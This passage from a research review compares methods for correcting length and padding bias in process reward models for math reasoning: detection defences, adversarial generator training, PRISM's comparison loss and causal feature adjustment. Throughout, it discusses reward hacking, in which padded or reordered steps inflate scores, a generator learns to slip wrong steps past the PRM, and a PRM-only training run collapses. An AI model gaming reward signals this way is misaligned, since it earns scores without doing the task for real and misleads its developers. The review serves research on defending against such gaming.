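The abstention rule fails because edited solutions score within the range of ordinary ones. If padding raises a solution's score from 0.50 to 0.60, the rule can't distinguish it from any other solution that scores 0.60. A second problem is that the rule, as printed, flags unusually low scores, although the edits matter most when they raise a score.

The step-penalty defence flagged more reordered solutions than padded ones, even though reordering doesn't change the number of steps. It flags an edited solution whose penalised score is more than 10% above the original's. For example, with a penalty of 0.02 per step, a five-step solution that scores 0.60 has a penalised score of 0.50, so the defence flags edited versions above 0.55. If reordering raises the PRM's score to 0.68, the penalised score is 0.58 and the defence flags the solution. If adding two recap steps raises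 the PRM's score to 0.68, the penalised score is 0.54 and the defence doesn't flag the solution. The flags for reordering therefore come from the rise in the PRM's own score. The penalty counters padding by cancelling the score gain, so a low detection rate for padding isn't necessarily a failure.

The critic and penalty flagging rules need the original solution's score, so a developer who has only the padded version can't use them. As printed, their formulas could also never flag an unedited solution, because a score can't be 10% higher than itself, so the reported false alarms must come from some other comparison. The third rule, abstention, doesn't need the original, but it detects nothing.

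### An opponent that writes harder mistakes

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, changed the training data instead of the scores. A second language model, the generator, rewrites correct steps from the MATH dataset to make them wrong, and the PRM judges whether each rewritten step is correct. The generator's reward is 1 if the PRM accepts a wrong step, 0 if the PRM rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM's reward is 1 for a right judgment and −1 for a wrong one. The two models train in turns, so the mistakes become harder to detect as the PRM improves.

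The generator first miscounted the odd faces in a problem about rolling dice. Later in training, on the same problem, it wrote a step whose calculations were correct but which used a plain average of two probabilities instead of a weighted one. A program decides whether each rewritten step is wrong by comparing its formulas, numbers and units with the original. Half of the PRM's examples are unaltered correct steps, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator.

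The researchers used the trained PRM to guide four solver models on five sets of problems, with up to five attempts at each step. They report an average lead of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, the strongest of the other trained PRMs, but a simple average of their printed scores gives a lead of 2.3 points. The new PRM led by about 5 points on OlympiadBench but was slightly behind on MATH500, whose problems are most like the training data.

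The method might reduce a length bias indirectly. If the PRM favoured long steps, the generator could exploit this by writing longer mistakes, and the PRM would learn to reject them. But the rewritten step must be between half and twice as long as the original, which limits this effect. The generator also isn't rewarded for padding a correct step, because it loses a point when the step is correct. If the generator did learn to write longer steps, most of the unusually long examples in training would be wrong, and the PRM might learn to penalise length itself. Juneja and colleagues didn't set out to measure length bias, so we can't tell from their accuracy figures which of these effects occurred.

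### Comparing steps instead of grading them

PRISM, the training method of Agrawal and colleagues, is their answer to PRMs that accept too many wrong steps. The usual cross-entropy loss grades each step separately. PRISM gives the PRM two possible next steps for the same unfinished solution, one right and one wrong, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\,(r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{wrong}}),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Only the gap between the scores counts. Scores of 0.85 and 0.80 give the same loss as 0.45 and 0.40, whereas cross-entropy would also push the first pair down and the second pair up.

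PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. The researchers raised the total to about 220,000 without new human labels by using later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps. In the baker problem, "45 ÷ 5 = 9 bags" is true, but it comes too early right after "6 trays of 8 rolls make 48 rolls", so it counts as the wrong next step. Training starts with pairs that the PRM already separates clearly, then moves on to pairs with closer scores. It leaves out pairs in which the PRM scores the wrong step higher.

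The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, tested on PRMBench.

| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None (original PRM) | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Usual loss, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Comparison loss, 12,000 pairs, easy to hard | 60.6% | 7.2% |
| PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The new loss accounts for much of the improvement, since the same number of pairs helped little with the usual loss. But the PRM also became stricter in general. On ProcessBench, it found more of the errors but accepted fewer of the error-free solutions, and its F1 fell from 66.1 to 64.8 on Omni-MATH and from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench. F1 hardly changed on the easier sets.

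PRMBench's category for redundant steps comes closest to a test of step inflation. The score in that category rose from 49.1 to 53.5 in the last round of training, and the score for spotting circular reasoning rose from 55.0 to 66.0. PRISM therefore seems to make the PRM somewhat less likely to reward repetition. PRMBench doesn't test length bias, though, because it doesn't compare the total scores of padded and unpadded solutions.

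The borrowed later steps could also introduce new biases. If two steps can come in either order and one is used as a wrong answer only because the original solution put it later, the PRM learns to penalise a harmless change of order. It may also learn to penalise concise solutions that skip an obvious step, because the next step then seems to come too early, and this would favour solutions with more steps. Running PRISM's PRM on the recaps and reorderings of *EST-PRM* would test for both biases.

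PRISM improved results on mathematics and programming problems in both best-of-N selection and guided search, including when a policy from a different model family generated the solutions. The mathematics tests were small, with 100 problems from MATH500 and the AIME 2024 exams.

### Averaging over suspicious features

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats style, step length and stock expressions as confounders, common causes that create a misleading link between two things. It argues that these features influence both the steps that models write and the people or programs that label them, so a PRM trained on those labels rewards the features along with correctness. In one of its examples, a step scored 0.973 even though it made the impossible requirement that a number be at least 5 and at most −5.

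They leave the PRM's weights alone and edit features of its internal state, which they found with sparse autoencoders trained on more than 190,000 steps. The researchers then compared wrong steps that had high scores with all other steps and selected the features whose activity differed most. To correct a score, they set a selected feature to each of its usual levels in turn, read off the PRM's score each time, and average the results according to how common each level is:

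$$\hat r = \sum_z P(z)\; r(\text{step, feature set to } z)$$

Suppose a feature is active in 20% of steps, and the PRM scores one step 0.90 with the feature on and 0.60 with it off. The corrected score is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.66, whether or not the feature was active in the original step.

Using the corrected scores to guide a search raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. The tests covered three policies and two PRMs, Math-Shepherd and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, and accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of policy, PRM and benchmark. Editing the selected features lowered the scores of overrated wrong steps by about 0.04 on average and barely changed the scores of other steps. Editing random features had almost no effect.

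The experiment doesn't show that any of the selected features represents length. Song and colleagues chose features that differed between overrated wrong steps and other steps. A feature could differ in this way because it responds to a hard topic or to the mistake itself. Lowering the score would then be good error detection, but it wouldn't remove a length bias. Song and colleagues also don't report whether the search produced shorter solutions.

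Their causal graph treats length as existing before the step and influencing it, while in CoLD's graph the step's content determines its length. Averaging over a confounder makes sense if the same step could have occurred with a different value of the confounder. A finished step has only one length, so averaging over an internal feature is at best an indirect way to estimate the score the PRM would have given a longer version.

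### What the corrections have been tested against

The experiments differ so much that their gains can't be ranked. The table shows what each correction was compared with and whether researchers also used it in reinforcement learning.

| Correction | Task | Comparison | Length | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLD (Zheng and colleagues) | Best-of-16 | Uncorrected PRMs and five other corrections | Shorter solutions | One policy, 1.5 billion parameters |
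| Three defences (Shihab and colleagues) | Detecting edited solutions | One another | One defence penalises steps | None |
| Adversarial training (Juneja and colleagues) | Guided solving | Other PRMs and prompting methods | Not a target | One policy, 12 billion parameters |
| PRISM (Agrawal and colleagues) | Best-of-N and guided search | Uncorrected PRM and ThinkPRM | Not a target | One policy, 1.5 billion parameters |
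| Causal adjustment (Song and colleagues) | Guided search | Uncorrected PRMs | Named but not measured | None |

The reinforcement learning results are encouraging but limited. Adding CoLD to the reward model ReasonFlux-PRM produced a policy that was more accurate on MATH500 and gave shorter responses. Training with the adversarially trained PRM raised Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on MATH500 from 76.8% to 86.8%. Its accuracy reached 83.0% with the ReST-MCTS PRM and 80.0% with a reward for correct answers.

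Compared with training on the original Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, PRISM raised accuracy from 31.2% to 42.5% on GSM8K and from 14.2% to 15.8% on MATH500, but lowered it by about a point on OlympiadBench. The results table omits the untrained policy, so it isn't clear that training with either reward improved the policy.

None of these three experiments was designed to test prolonged training, in which a small remaining bias has the most time to grow. Failures can appear late, as in Cheng and colleagues' PRM-only run, which was stable for about 270 updates before it collapsed. PURE and conditional reward modelling have been tested under those conditions, but they change how step rewards are combined or what those rewards estimate, and don't specifically correct the effect of wordiness on the PRM's scores.

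No one tested any of the five corrections on agents. CoLD's penalty would need rescaling for agents, because their necessary steps can be far longer than a line of mathematics. At 0.0001 per token, an action that writes a 2,000-token file would lose 0.2. When the estimator outputs 0.3, raising the PRM score from 0 to 1 adds only 0.3.
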